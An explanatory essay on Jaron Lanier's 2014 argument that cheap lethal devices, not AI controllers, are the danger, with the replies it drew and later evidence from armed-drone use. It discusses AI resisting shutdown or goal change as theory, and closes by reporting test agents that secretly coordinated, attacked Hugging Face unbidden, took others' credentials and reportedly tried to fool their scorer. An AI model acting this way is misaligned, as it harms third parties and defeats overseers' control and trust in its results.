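# Jaron Lanier's actuator argument: are cheap weapons the danger, or the AI that might control them?

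## The drone thought experiment and the argument Lanier draws from it

Jaron Lanier's actuator argument holds that the danger is cheap devices able to do physical harm, and that it hardly matters whether people or an artificial intelligence (AI) send them out. Lanier (2014) built the argument on a thought experiment in *The Myth Of AI*, a talk that the online magazine Edge published on 14 November 2014. Suppose somebody invents a small drone that a 3-D printer can make very cheaply and that will fly off and kill a person.

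Lanier offered two versions of what happens next. In one, "some disaffected teenagers, or terrorists, or whoever" print a great many drones, which kill people at random. There are too many to track down, and new ones keep appearing. In the other, an AI, or "some kind of big data scheme", does the same with no person directing it, taking over 3-D printers and sending the drones out to kill. Lanier thought it made no difference which of the two happened, because the actuator, "the interface to physicality", causes the problem. He added that with enough drones, the sender could even be "an utterly random process".

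### Actuator, controller, autonomy

An actuator is a device that carries out decisions in the physical world, such as a motor, a printer or an armed drone. *Agent Systems*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, divides any agent into a body and a controller. Sensors in the body send information about the surroundings to the controller, the controller sends commands back, and actuators "convert commands into actions". The controller therefore decides what the actuator does. It is a group of people in Lanier's first scenario and a program in his second.

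Lanier uses "actuator" more narrowly than the textbook does, with only physical effects in mind. In *Agents and Environments*, from a later edition, Poole and Mackworth count speaking and posting to a website among an agent's actions, alongside steering a vehicle or moving a robot arm. In Lanier's sense, presumably, a program that talks a man into a shooting has no actuator of its own, and the gun is the actuator. The printers in the AI scenario are also actuators, so the AI uses one kind of actuator to make another.

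Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. It comes in degrees, and in November 2014 people disagreed about where to draw the line. *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014), a New York Times report published two days before Lanier's talk appeared on Edge, described a missile test off California. Halfway to its target, the missile cut contact with its operators and selected one of three ships to attack. According to *'Smart bombs' that can pick whom to kill*, Gulf News' reprint of the report, the Pentagon had distinguished in 2012 between semiautonomous weapons, whose targets a human operator chooses, and fully autonomous ones, which find and attack targets without intervention. The Pentagon classed the new missile as semiautonomous. Mark Gubrud, a physicist and critic of such weapons, called it "artificial intelligence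 outside human control". Paul Scharre, who had led the group that wrote the Pentagon's rules, thought it fair to ask whether the missile crossed the line.

The AI in Lanier's second scenario has much more autonomy than that missile. Nobody launches it at a target, and it acquires its own weapons.

### The warnings Lanier was answering

Lanier, born in 1960, had worked in the field himself. He co-founded VPL Research, the first company to sell virtual-reality goggles, and had worked at Microsoft since 2006. He had also been chief scientist of the company whose purchase took Google into face recognition. John Brockman, who introduced the talk on Edge, recalls that Lanier visited him in San Francisco, thinking about news reports on Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and talked for an hour without interruption.

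Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had been warning about AI for months. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* recounts that he brought up *The Terminator* on CNBC in June and wrote on Twitter in August that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". In October, at an MIT symposium, he said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* that he also called there for an international regulatory framework.

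Hawking had given his warning in May, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They argued that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". In Lanier's thought experiment, by contrast, the drones kill just as many people no matter who controls them, or whether anyone does.

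Musk's August message had also recommended *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, explains the book's central worry that an AI able to improve itself might quickly far surpass human ability. Even with a harmless objective, such as winning a game, it might gather resources, invent technology or take steps to stop anyone switching it off, with as little regard for people as people have for ants. In this scenario, the danger is the controller, which finds actuators for itself as it needs them.

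Some had already told Musk that he was worrying about the wrong thing. In a reply that The Christian Science Monitor quotes, the investor Roger McNamee called worrying about AI "irrelevant" and pointed to mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, unwinnable wars and pollution as worse problems. Lanier went further. He accepted the feared catastrophe for the sake of argument, but denied that AI was the important part of it.

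Brockman considered the subject "hardly new territory". The forerunners he named were Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had warned in 2000 about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and the cosmologist Martin Rees, author of *Our Final Hour*. John Markoff walked in as Lanier was about to leave. When he heard what Lanier and Brockman had been discussing, he told Brockman to read his piece in the next week's paper. The arms-control specialists in that piece cared a great deal about the question Lanier had just set aside. According to Gulf News, Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control told Markoff that his group was concerned with how weapons' targets are determined and, "more importantly who determines them".

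### The argument in five premises

In the talk the argument takes up only a few paragraphs, and Lanier does not number its steps. Set out in order, they are these:

1. The harm is the same in both scenarios. The AI is "doing exactly the same thing" as the teenagers or terrorists.
2. So the actuator causes the problem. The AI component would be "only ambiguously there and of little importance".
3. No AI of 2014 could run such a swarm ("There isn't an AI algorithm that's good enough"), while harmful actuators were on their way: "There are about to be a whole bunch of those."
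4. Policy should therefore aim at actuators. Going after the "autonomy algorithm" is "totally misdirected", and keeping people from doing harm with the devices will take "some kind of new societal structure that isn't perfect anarchy".
5. Talk of dangerous AI lets technologists avoid that political problem. "Nobody in the tech world wants to face that", he said, and people there escape into fantasies about AI instead.

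Premises 1 and 2 make a causal claim through something like a controlled comparison. The drones stay the same, the sender changes, and the deaths do not change, but only because Lanier stipulates that they don't. The argument depends on the step from "the harm is the same" to "the actuator causes it". A printed drone still needs something to launch it, so the controller cannot be wholly irrelevant. The most charitable reading is that controllers are interchangeable and actuators are not. The teenagers could still print drones without the AI, but without drones neither would have anything to kill with. That would explain why Lanier thinks that preventing AI for ever would have "nothing to do with the actual problem that we fear".

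Lanier's comparison doesn't address whether an AI and a gang of teenagers are equally likely to obtain a swarm of drones, or equally hard to stop once they have one. Both scenarios start after those matters are settled. Russell, and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would press him on both questions.

Premise 3 makes two forecasts, one about AI and one about the spread of harmful devices, and the first had much better support. Most of the field agreed with Lanier about AI. A year later, Khatchadourian wrote that AI systems "can barely guide robots to open doors", and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told him that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like true AI within five to ten years. Lanier also qualified his claim with "for the time being". He gave no evidence that harmful devices would spread, and said of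 the killer drones that "maybe that problem will never take place anyway". Markoff did provide some evidence, reporting that the computer hardware inside self-guiding weapons had become "relatively inexpensive — and expendable", but he was writing about arms manufacturers, not people with 3-D printers. Events since 2014 have tested both forecasts.

Premise 4, the policy claim, also contains two ideas, and either could be true without the other. The first is that society must keep killer drones from spreading. This depends only on Lanier's forecast that such devices are coming and the ordinary observation that some people would misuse them, not on any claim about AI. The second is that work on the AI itself is misdirected. Lanier has two reasons for this, and a critic has to refute both. If the causal claim is right, a capable AI would add little to the danger even if somebody built one, and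 if the forecast about AI is right, there is no such AI to worry about yet. The forecast could stop being true simply because time passes, and the case for ignoring the AI would then rest entirely on the causal claim.

The policy claim also depends on controlling actuators being feasible, which Lanier does not argue for. His own example makes this look hard. A drone that anyone can print is, for practical purposes, a design file plus some common materials, and a government would have nearly as much trouble tracking the file as tracking a piece of software. Lanier seems to see the difficulty, since he asks for a new structure of society rather than a licence or a ban, but he does not describe that structure.

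Premise 5 is a claim about motive. It depends on the policy claim, because technologists can only be avoiding a problem that exists, but nothing else in the argument depends on it. Somebody could agree with Lanier about drones and still think he is wrong about why his colleagues talk about AI. Premise 5 also has the least support. "Nobody" is too strong even for late 2014. Hawking and his co-authors, two of them among the best-known scientists warning about AI, had mentioned the proposed treaty against autonomous weapons in the same article as their warning, and delegates from dozens of nations were meeting in Geneva that week to consider restrictions. Lanier could fairly answer that all this concerned states' arsenals. Neither Musk in his reported remarks nor Hawking and his co-authors in their article addressed the separate question of how to keep cheap weapons away from everybody else.

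### The mythology of AI

Lanier presents the drone thought experiment late in a talk in which he argues that AI's techniques are useful but its mythology does harm. The mythology, which he compares to a religion with an end of days and a supreme being to hold in awe, is the belief that programs are turning into a new form of life that will surpass people and take over. He says this belief produces "AI winters", in which overpromising ends in disappointment, lost funding and ruined careers. He also says it leads people to trust Netflix or Amazon recommendations that they have no baseline for judging, and hides the millions of human translators whose unpaid work, gathered every day, keeps automatic translation running. In all these cases Lanier likes the technology and objects to the story people tell about it: "the mythology is the problem, not the algorithms." He makes the same complaint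 about catastrophe, where he thinks the story draws attention away from weapons and the politics of controlling them. A person could accept either argument without the other, though. Someone who thinks AI is entirely real could still want to start with the drones, and someone who finds talk of superintelligence quasi-religious might still worry about what a capable program would do with a printer.

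### How far the claim goes

Lanier was not arguing against AI research. He described himself as "very much a participant" in the community that improves these algorithms and actuators, and said it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. He said he picked the drone as "a random one" from "so many technologies I could use for this". His argument is meant to cover any actuator that can do harm, though he gave no other examples.

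Lanier thought humanlike machines likely by around 2100, according to a Vanity Fair article cited by the blogger Rick Searle. At the end of November 2014, Searle observed on his blog, Utopia or Dystopia, that none of that autumn's prominent AI sceptics thought human-level machine intelligence impossible in theory. But Lanier objected to how people described the programs of the day.

Lanier has kept to that position since. In an interview with Undark a few years later, he said the problem was "the storytelling", not the code, the engineering or the math. In a 2023 New Yorker essay, *There Is No A.I.*, he argued that people can control the new technology but must first stop mythologizing it. Talking to UnHerd that May, he agreed that people could use the new technologies "to destroy ourselves" and said he was "not anti-doomist". He objected to treating AI as an alien intelligence, which in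 his view leaves people with fewer choices about what to do. As a comparison, he gave the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner whose flight-correction software was involved in two fatal crashes. He blamed the way Boeing had sold and documented the software and trained pilots for it, and thought the software itself was probably useful.

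## Does it matter who controls the drones? The replies of 2014

John Brockman asked for comments of up to 500 words on Lanier's talk and told contributors they didn't have to limit themselves to its contents. Edge lists eighteen respondents. Several used that freedom to argue about superintelligence instead of drones.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, discusses only AI and its future abilities. The same is true of the passages by the physicist Lee Smolin and the psychologist Steven Pinker that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), which appeared four days after the talk. The roboticist Rodney Brooks touches on actuators, and Stuart Russell brings them up at the end of an argument about goals. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, mentions "deciding whom to kill on the battlefield", but her concern is with the decision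 rather than the weapon, and she treats it as an ethical question that jurists, philosophers and others should work through slowly. Muehlhauser, who was not one of the eighteen, attacks the actuator claim directly in a note.

### How soon, and how easy to fix

Smolin was puzzled by people who worry about AI, because "all they seem to offer is a prediction based on Moore's law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Hardly anybody in the exchange defended that prediction. Kelly wrote in *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, his reply to Lanier on The Technium, that AI researchers could show him exponential growth in processors and data but not in intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure. Lanier had mocked similar reasoning about brain science, because knowing that you are accelerating doesn't tell you that you will arrive soon if you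 don't know how far away the goal is. Muehlhauser disowned the prediction too. He expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI scientists did. Their median answers in a survey were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. According to MIRI's post, he wanted to start preparing early because making such a system safe might take decades.

Brooks expected a much longer wait. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published on Robohub in 2014, three days before the talk, he argued that deep learning can enable a machine to pick out pictures of cats without giving it intentions or any idea of what a cat is. His example was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his previous company, iRobot, which he thought was perhaps the most wilful robot in the world, though it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle. A malevolent AI would have to understand the world,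 understand people well enough to outwit them, and have "dexterous hands and/or other tools that could out manipulate people". Brooks thought this would most likely take centuries.

Brooks counted actuators among the things an AI would lack, while Lanier expected the world to fill up with them. But killing at random takes much less than Brooks thought a malevolent AI would need. A cheap drone is not dexterous, and whatever sends it out need not outwit anyone or wish them ill. A machine that understands people no better than a Roomba does could kill this way, as could Lanier's "utterly random process". Brooks's reasons for not worrying concern malevolence, which neither Lanier's scenario nor Russell's argument requires.

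Kelly gave another reason not to worry: "We'll reprogram the AIs if we are not satisfied with their performance." This remedy changes the algorithm, and Lanier thought effort spent there was wasted. It should work for a product whose makers want it to behave, but teenagers running a program to kill people would be unlikely to install the correction. Kelly added that, as far as he could tell, AIs had not yet made a decision that their creators regretted. In MIRI's post, Muehlhauser gave the counterexample of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated algorithms nearly bankrupted it "faster than any human could react". Those algorithms had no actuators in Lanier's physical sense.

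Kelly also counted Lanier among the people who had "raised an alarm about AI", which is nearly the opposite of what Lanier had done. Such confusion was common. Two months later, MIRI replied to Brooks and the philosopher John Searle in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), complaining that the debate had become a referendum on people's associations with the word "AI". Lanier had also complained that the word covers both the technical work and the mythology, so the vocabulary "undermines you at every turn".

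All these replies concern Lanier's forecast that no AI could run such a swarm for the time being. They neither support nor weaken his causal claim. Even if a capable AI is three centuries away, people can still ask whether it would matter that an AI rather than a gang controlled the drones.

### Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell took his title from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 called hopes of getting power from atoms "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell used the story to argue against Brooks that something experts call impossible may be hours rather than centuries away. He didn't think it proved anything about AI, but he thought a warning needs only a convincing argument that the danger has more than an infinitesimal chance of being real.

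His argument begins with decisions. In a passage that AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes, he says that the main worry is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality ones. Quality here depends on a utility function, a rule *U* that gives every outcome a score. If *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *s*, the action's expected utility is

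Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*),

with the sum running over all the outcomes. A better decision-maker is one that more reliably finds the actions for which this number is high. Nothing in the procedure checks that the scores are the right ones. People have to supply those, and Russell thought human values "very difficult to pin down".

Russell then brings in instrumental goals, the things an agent seeks because they help with its other goals. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire physical and computational resources, even if it values neither for its own sake. A system cannot finish its task if it is switched off, and it can usually do the task better with more resources. Lanier never explains why the AI in his story takes over 3-D printers, but on Russell's account it would have a reason to, because printers are a resource.

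Russell also explains how a small omission in the goal could do great damage. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a program divides ten hectares between a factory and a park, and its objective counts only the factory's output. The best plan by that measure has no park, although the people who wrote the objective would gladly have given up some output to keep one. This happens often but not always, because the extremes appear only where the neglected thing uses up something that the objective could use, as the park uses up land.

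In the final step of his argument, Russell wrote that such a system could have access through the Internet to billions of screens and "most of our infrastructure", and that what it did there might be irreversible.

Russell doesn't mention drones, but this last step is awkward for Lanier. A killer drone has one use, and somebody is likely to die whoever launches it, so the sender seems not to matter. A power grid or a screen is harmless until someone misuses it, and the harm then depends a great deal on how cleverly they do so. Lanier said he had picked the drone at random, but few other technologies would have suited his argument so well. He could answer that infrastructure can also be protected at the actuator. A mechanical stop on a valve works equally well against a badly designed AI and a malicious teenager, but only if somebody remembered to install it.

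Russell later returned to the screens in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, where his example of a machine with the wrong objective was the social-media algorithm that learns to get more clicks by manipulating what people prefer. Lanier made a similar point in his own talk, saying that a recommendation engine that learns from people it has already influenced may turn into "a system that measures which manipulations work". He called the result a rise of nonsense, not of evil, so he presumably wouldn't have classed it with the drones. But he was still describing harm that an algorithm causes through a device nobody would think of banning.

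Russell and Lanier agreed on policy more than it seems. Russell thought that regulating basic AI research would be infeasible and "misdirected", a word Lanier also used for working on autonomy algorithms. But Russell wanted the field to change its aim to building systems that are provably aligned with human values, much as fusion researchers treat containment as part of their job. If that succeeded, it would deal with the AI that takes over printers, but teenagers would still have drones.

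### Would an intelligent machine want to dominate?

Pinker complained that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, an ability that does not supply the goal itself. Despots want power, he argued, because of how natural selection shaped humans. He repeated the point in 2015, when, according to Shermer (2017) in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, he suggested that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

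Muehlhauser agreed with the premise, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that an agent's intelligence and its goals are separate matters. But he didn't find it reassuring. His example in MIRI's post is an AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The best way to do that is to turn all available resources into computers and get rid of anything that might interfere, including people, who can make nuclear bombs and rival AIs. Bostrom calls aims like gathering resources and removing threats convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different final goals would all have reason to pursue them.

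Self-improvement is another, and so is what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, an agent's interest in keeping its present goals. If somebody gave the pi machine a new goal, it would calculate fewer digits, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Muehlhauser gave the same answer to Kelly, who could not see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable. Muehlhauser made an exception for an agent that strongly trusts whoever is making the change.

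The reply works for a machine that pursues one goal without limit and is strong enough to win. Muehlhauser thought the same logic held for "almost any goal function", which is a strong claim. A program that has to find a thousand digits of pi and then stop has little use for a planet full of computers, and a weak program that attacked people would lose. Muehlhauser knew the objection about limited goals and referred readers to Bostrom's book for the answer. Still, he was right that Pinker had argued only against machines with a lust for power, which the pi machine lacks. Pinker's point doesn't address the danger from Lanier's teenagers either, because they already want to kill people and lack only the means.

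### Hands or brains

Muehlhauser objected that calling the AI component unimportant compared with the actuators is like saying that humans rule the planet "because of our actuators" rather than because of their superior intelligence.

This contains a good argument. A tiger's body has better weapons than a person's, but people worked out how to make spears, rifles and drones. Their actuators are therefore largely a product of their intelligence, so it is odd to take the actuators as given and then ask whether the intelligence makes any difference.

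But Muehlhauser is comparing species that are very far apart in ability, while Lanier is comparing an AI with some teenagers at a task simple enough for both. If two people of unequal intelligence each hold a loaded gun, the gun accounts for most of the danger. Muehlhauser's objection works only if the AI is much more capable than the people it replaces, and Lanier denied that any such AI was in sight. Lanier's claim that the controller matters little therefore depends on that forecast, and both weaken as AI improves.

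### What the fixed drones hide

Even without a superintelligence, Lanier's comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. He assumes the same drones and the same deaths whoever the sender is, so he shows only that the sender makes no further difference once the number of drones and their success are fixed. The sender may still affect both. By the same reasoning, generals would be unimportant, because two armies of equal size, equally well placed and equally successful in battle, do the same damage.

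Statisticians distinguish the direct effect of a cause, with the steps in between held fixed, from its total effect, which also includes what the cause does through those steps. Lanier's comparison concerns a direct effect, but anyone deciding whether to worry about AI needs to know the total effect.

In Lanier's own second scenario, the number of drones depends on who sends them. The AI is "taking over 3-D printers", which presumably belong to other people, and if it can take over ten, it can perhaps take over ten thousand. The teenagers have to find their printers one by one, unless they are unusually good hackers. In that case the AI is not "doing exactly the same thing" as the teenagers, though Lanier stipulates that it is.

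He also chose random killing, where skill matters least. Killing one particular judge in a moving car requires much better control of the drone than killing just anyone.

Who controls the drones also affects how hard the attacks are to stop. Teenagers sleep, quarrel and boast, and the police can arrest them. A program does none of those things and can't be arrested. It may also be running in many copies, and if Russell and Muehlhauser are right, a capable one would have a reason to resist being stopped. But a program could be easier to stop in some ways. One flaw in it might let defenders bring down every drone at once, and a random process can't adapt to anything they do.

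Lanier also doesn't make clear how much the drone does by itself. He says it "can go buzz around and kill somebody". If it finds its own victim, then by the textbook definition it has a controller on board, and the teenagers are relying on autonomy too. The two scenarios would then have similar results partly because a program picks the victims in both. If a person has to fly each drone, the teenagers can use only as many drones as they have pilots.

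Lanier's best answer is still that neither a person nor an AI can do this harm without the drones. Neither Russell nor Muehlhauser disputes that, and it is a good reason to care about drones. But it shows only that the drones are necessary, and the number of deaths can still depend on who or what controls them.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show when the controller matters. Suppose that

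attacks that succeed = the smaller of (drones available, flights the controllers can manage) × success rate.

Each day 100 drones are available, each drone flies once, and 20% of flights succeed. Ten pilots can manage five flights each, so they fly 50 drones and leave 50 unused. An autonomous system that can manage 500 flights uses all 100. The table also gives the results with half as many drones.

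| Controller | Drones available per day | Flights it can manage | Drones flown | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pilots | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Autonomous system | 100 | 500 | 100 | 20 |
| Ten pilots | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Autonomous system | 50 | 500 | 50 | 10 |

Whether the controller matters depends on whether drones or pilots are in short supply. With 100 drones a day, there are too few pilots, so replacing them with the autonomous system doubles the number of successful attacks. With 50 drones a day, the replacement makes no difference, and Lanier is right.

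Lanier thought that with enough drones, even a random process could send them. In this example, however, having more drones makes the controller more important. At 600 drones a day, the pilots still carry out only 10 successful attacks, while the autonomous system carries out 100. Lanier's remark holds only for drones that need no pilot, and those are already autonomous.

The best countermeasure also depends on the controller. Cutting the supply of drones from 100 to 50 wouldn't reduce the pilots' successes, because they weren't using the other 50. Arresting five of the pilots would cut their successes from 10 to 5. The autonomous system has no pilots to arrest, but halving the number of drones would cut its successes from 20 to 10. So autonomy matters, contrary to what Lanier said, and it increases the value of the limits on drones that he wanted.

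The conclusion here depends on two assumptions. The first is that the autonomous system aims exactly as well as the pilots. If 40% of its flights succeeded, it would get 20 successes from only 50 drones, and the controller would matter even when drones were scarce. If 10% succeeded, it would need all 100 drones just to match the pilots. The second assumption, which Lanier shares, is that the controller cannot affect the supply. An AI that could take over printers would soon make up for the missing 50 drones, unless the limit covered the printers too.

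## What drones and AI agents have shown since

### Who has armed drones now

Lanier's forecast about devices has largely come true. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, reports in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 non-state armed groups had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. They include insurgents, militias, gangs and transnational cartels. In 2025 they operated drones in at least 17 countries, including Mexico, Myanmar and Syria. Many adapt ordinary commercial drones, which cost less than $1,000 each, according to BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups*.

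Drone attacks in Colombia rose steeply, though counts differ. ACLED counted 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, The Guardian reported, while the defence ministry counted none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. The attacks also spread from 12 municipalities to 41.

In late October 2025 the jihadist group Islamic State West Africa Province used armed drones in simultaneous attacks on four Nigerian army positions. ADF Magazine (2026), which US Africa Command publishes, reports that the attackers killed five soldiers and burned a base before the army drove them off, killing 50. Analysts recorded nearly 60 drone attacks in Africa that year, almost three times as many as in 2024, and ADF Magazine attributes more than half of them to two groups based in Mali. Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* cites an ACLED count of at least 69 drone strikes in Mali and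 Burkina Faso since 2023 by one of the two, an al-Qaeda affiliate known as JNIM. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) gives more than 100 cases over three years across the wider Sahel. In January 2026 another joint assault by drones and ground fighters killed nine Nigerian soldiers. It is unclear how many of the deaths in such attacks the drones caused.

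The people flying these drones belong to organised groups with commanders and enemies, and in Colombia they have mostly attacked police, army patrols and rival groups, so this isn't the wave of random killing that Lanier imagined. The numbers are also small compared with other violence. ACLED recorded more than 185,000 violent events worldwide in 2025. In the first eleven months of that year, one Sudanese paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, killed over 4,200 civilians, partly by older means such as executions and the shelling of residential areas.

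Nobody has measured what held the wave back, but there are some plausible reasons. Small drones are difficult to fly into a target by hand, jamming brings many of them down, and a camera drone does little harm until somebody arms it. Armed groups also have reason to choose their targets, since a group that wants to control a province gains more from hitting the barracks than from killing people at random.

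That last reason counts against Lanier's causal claim. The quadcopter that drops a grenade on a patrol may be the same model that films a wedding, so how it is used depends a great deal on who owns it. Lanier could reply that the wedding photographer's drone is a different actuator because it has no grenade. This seems right, but it makes the explosive the scarce part. "A whole bunch" of cheap drones is then less alarming than it sounded in 2014.

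### What software adds to a drone

Both armies in the war in Ukraine use small drones that a pilot steers by live video over a radio link. Once the pilot has chosen a target, software can now take over for the last stretch of the flight, so the drone keeps going if jamming cuts the link. The benefit of this software is the closest thing to a measurement of what Lanier called the "autonomy algorithm".

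*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest figures and draws on dozens of interviews. Euromaidan Press' summary of a *Forbes* report (2025) gives a Ukrainian drone commander's more sceptical view. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a later official trial in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. The OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates from that September.

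| Source | Flown by hand | Guided by software | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% succeed; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% succeed | Interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and company staff |
| Euromaidan Press | A skilled, well-equipped pilot can reach 80% | 80% hit | Developers' claim for the software; the commander's opinion for the pilots |
| Ukraine's Ministry of Defence | Not tested | Six of seven makers hit a moving vehicle at least twice in three tries | Official trial with one scenario for all makers |

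None of these is a controlled experiment. Some of the people CSIS interviewed sell the software, although Bondar says interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the figures. A strike counts as a success if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", even if it hits a tank without destroying it. The commander in the *Forbes* report had tried the software a couple of times and found the results "quite inconclusive", because the target had to stand out clearly from its background.

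The ministry's trial gives a rough check on CSIS's figures. If each attempt hits with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least two hits in three is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. A maker whose drones hit 75% of the time would pass 84% of such trials, and one whose drones hit 20% of the time would pass about 10%. Six passes out of seven fits CSIS's range for guided drones and would be extremely unlikely at its rate for hand-flown ones. But the makers were showing their products on a test course, and the ministry mentions neither jamming nor enemy fire.

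If the CSIS figures are even roughly right, the software had the same effect as a much larger supply of drones. Units that had needed eight or nine drones for each target could often manage with one or two. Bondar describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, though her ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. The worked example above, which assumed equal aim, was therefore too generous to Lanier.

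The gain goes mostly to people who fly badly. Compared with highly skilled pilots, the same figures imply an improvement of only about 1.4 to 2.7 times. Soldiers can learn to use the guided systems in half an hour to a day. This partly supports Lanier, because good software makes the people who send drones more interchangeable, and a disaffected teenager would no longer need to be a good pilot. But this change comes from the algorithm, which Lanier thought it was "totally misdirected" to work on.

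AI-guided drones spread slowly at first, then quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that the Ukrainian and Russian armies were still having trouble using machine learning on drones. The war-reporting site Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range ones. Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, which could reflect more guided drones as well as better ones. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones, which can fly over 200 km, in about three months, and that most Hornet strikes in that period relied on AI guidance.

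According to the ministry, a person still decides on each strike. The Ukrainian figures therefore show what happens when software takes over flying from the pilot, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if it also replaced the person who decides to attack.

### The "Slaughterbots" dispute

Stuart Russell had already argued that removing the pilot makes a small drone a different kind of weapon. In 2017 he helped make and appeared in "Slaughterbots", a short film in which militaries build tiny autonomous drones that can fly up to a person's head and explode. Terrorists soon get them and carry out mass killings around the world. The scenario is close to Lanier's, except that the drones come from an arms factory instead of a 3-D printer.

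Russell drew a different lesson from it. Because drones that find their own victims need no pilots, a few people could send as many as they can buy. On this view, autonomy turns cheap drones from small weapons into weapons of mass destruction. Russell wanted a treaty against such weapons, which would restrict devices because they are autonomous. That policy does not obviously fit Lanier's choice between actuators and algorithms.

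Paul Scharre, who had led the work on the Pentagon's autonomy rules, called the film "very much science fiction" in IEEE Spectrum (2017). He accepted that the technology existed but objected that the film needed four further assumptions (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018): governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, no defence would work against them, governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

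Russell and three co-authors answered Scharre point by point, who replied in IEEE Spectrum (2018) that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible. They disagreed about politics and how institutions would respond.

Events have made two of the assumptions look more plausible. Ukraine's output in 2024 shows that a state at war can build small drones in the millions, though it builds them to fight an army, not to massacre civilians. Software guidance also weakens jamming, one of the best defences. The *Forbes* report said that jamming stopped at least half of the small attack drones before they reached a target. It is much less effective against a drone that no longer needs its pilot. The other two assumptions have not come true in Africa or Colombia. Armed groups there have adapted commercial drones and have not needed leaked military ones, and the October attack on four Nigerian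 positions, though coordinated, was far smaller than anything in the film.

After a group attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones, Scharre predicted more attacks by non-state groups, at larger scales and with greater autonomy. But Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, thought it unlikely that such groups would reach a scale that justified the term "weapons of mass destruction". He was right that there would be more attacks, and so far he has been right that they would not amount to mass destruction. Greater autonomy has come mainly to the armies in Ukraine. BISI describes the drones it covers as generally remote-controlled, with little decision-making of their own.

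According to Mind Matters, Scharre thought terrorists could already get the underlying technology. If he was right, it was already too late in 2018 to do what Lanier hoped and keep the devices away from everyone who might misuse them. States can still affect how many such weapons exist, how well they work and what defences they meet.

### Damage without a device

In July 2026 AI agents did damage that nobody had ordered, without an actuator of Lanier's kind. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, without some of the safeguards that its public models have. It meant each agent to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People had told the agents to hack something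 else, but "No human directed the attack", according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026).

Accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI (2026) said in July that they were looking for solutions to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that they already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. METR relied heavily on AI tools to read some 1,300 long transcripts, and warned that those tools were often unreliable. On either account, the agents sought internet access and other people's credentials because these helped with a narrow task, much as Russell had argued in 2014 that a capable system would acquire resources.

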